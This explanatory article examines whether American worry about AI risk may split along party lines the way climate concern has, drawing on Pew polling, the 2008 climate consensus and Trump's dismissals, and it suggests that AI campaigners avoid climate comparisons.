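Most people understand war in much the same way, but they disagree about climate change, so comparing AI to it suggests an emergency to some listeners and a hoax to others. The comparison could therefore make some people more worried about AI and others less worried, while the average level of worry stayed the same. To detect this, a researcher would have to give some people a warning about AI alone and others the same warning with the climate comparison, then analyze the results separately for each political party.

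### Whether AI inherits the climate divide

Americans disagree about climate change largely along party lines. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called it a major threat to the country. The Republican figure was still 24 percent in 2025, according to Brooklyn College's *Climate Activists Say U.S. Will Lose Economic Hegemony Without Clean Energy Investment*.

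Worry about AI did not follow this pattern, at least until 2025. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, reports that conservatives were more hostile than liberals to AI that made important decisions. Pew found in the same year that 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were almost level, at 50 and 51 percent. The following month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill, a margin that would be hard to imagine on climate policy. However, the polls asked about AI in general, and some respondents may have been thinking about uses such as chatbots in schools rather than extinction.

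The parties were once closer on climate change too. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, promised to cap emissions. That year the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich appeared in an advertisement with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, calling for action on the climate. Gingrich later called it the dumbest thing he had done in years. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that many Republican voters turned against climate science because they heard Democratic politicians champion it. If they are right, people can politicise a danger by supporting action on it as well as by denying it.

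President Trump is now giving Republicans a similar signal about AI by dismissing warnings about it along with those about global warming. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) notes that he also says restraining AI would help China. In 2012 he wrote that the Chinese had invented the idea of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Boston 25 News that Guterres's talk of killer robots was no more useful than Trump's dismissal, and that both "push people to pick a team". The polls from 2025 are too old to show whether Trump's remarks have changed Republican opinion. Schliesser, who associates fear of AI with the libertarian right, doesn't think either fear has become firmly attached to one side.

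People who want stricter control of AI can unintentionally encourage the same division. Heatmap's comparison of the AI industry with Exxon will probably alarm readers who blame Exxon for its conduct. Robson thinks the case against Exxon is a conspiracy theory, so he took the comparison as a reason to dismiss the warning about AI. A campaigner who needs Republican votes for an AI law may therefore do better not to mention climate change.
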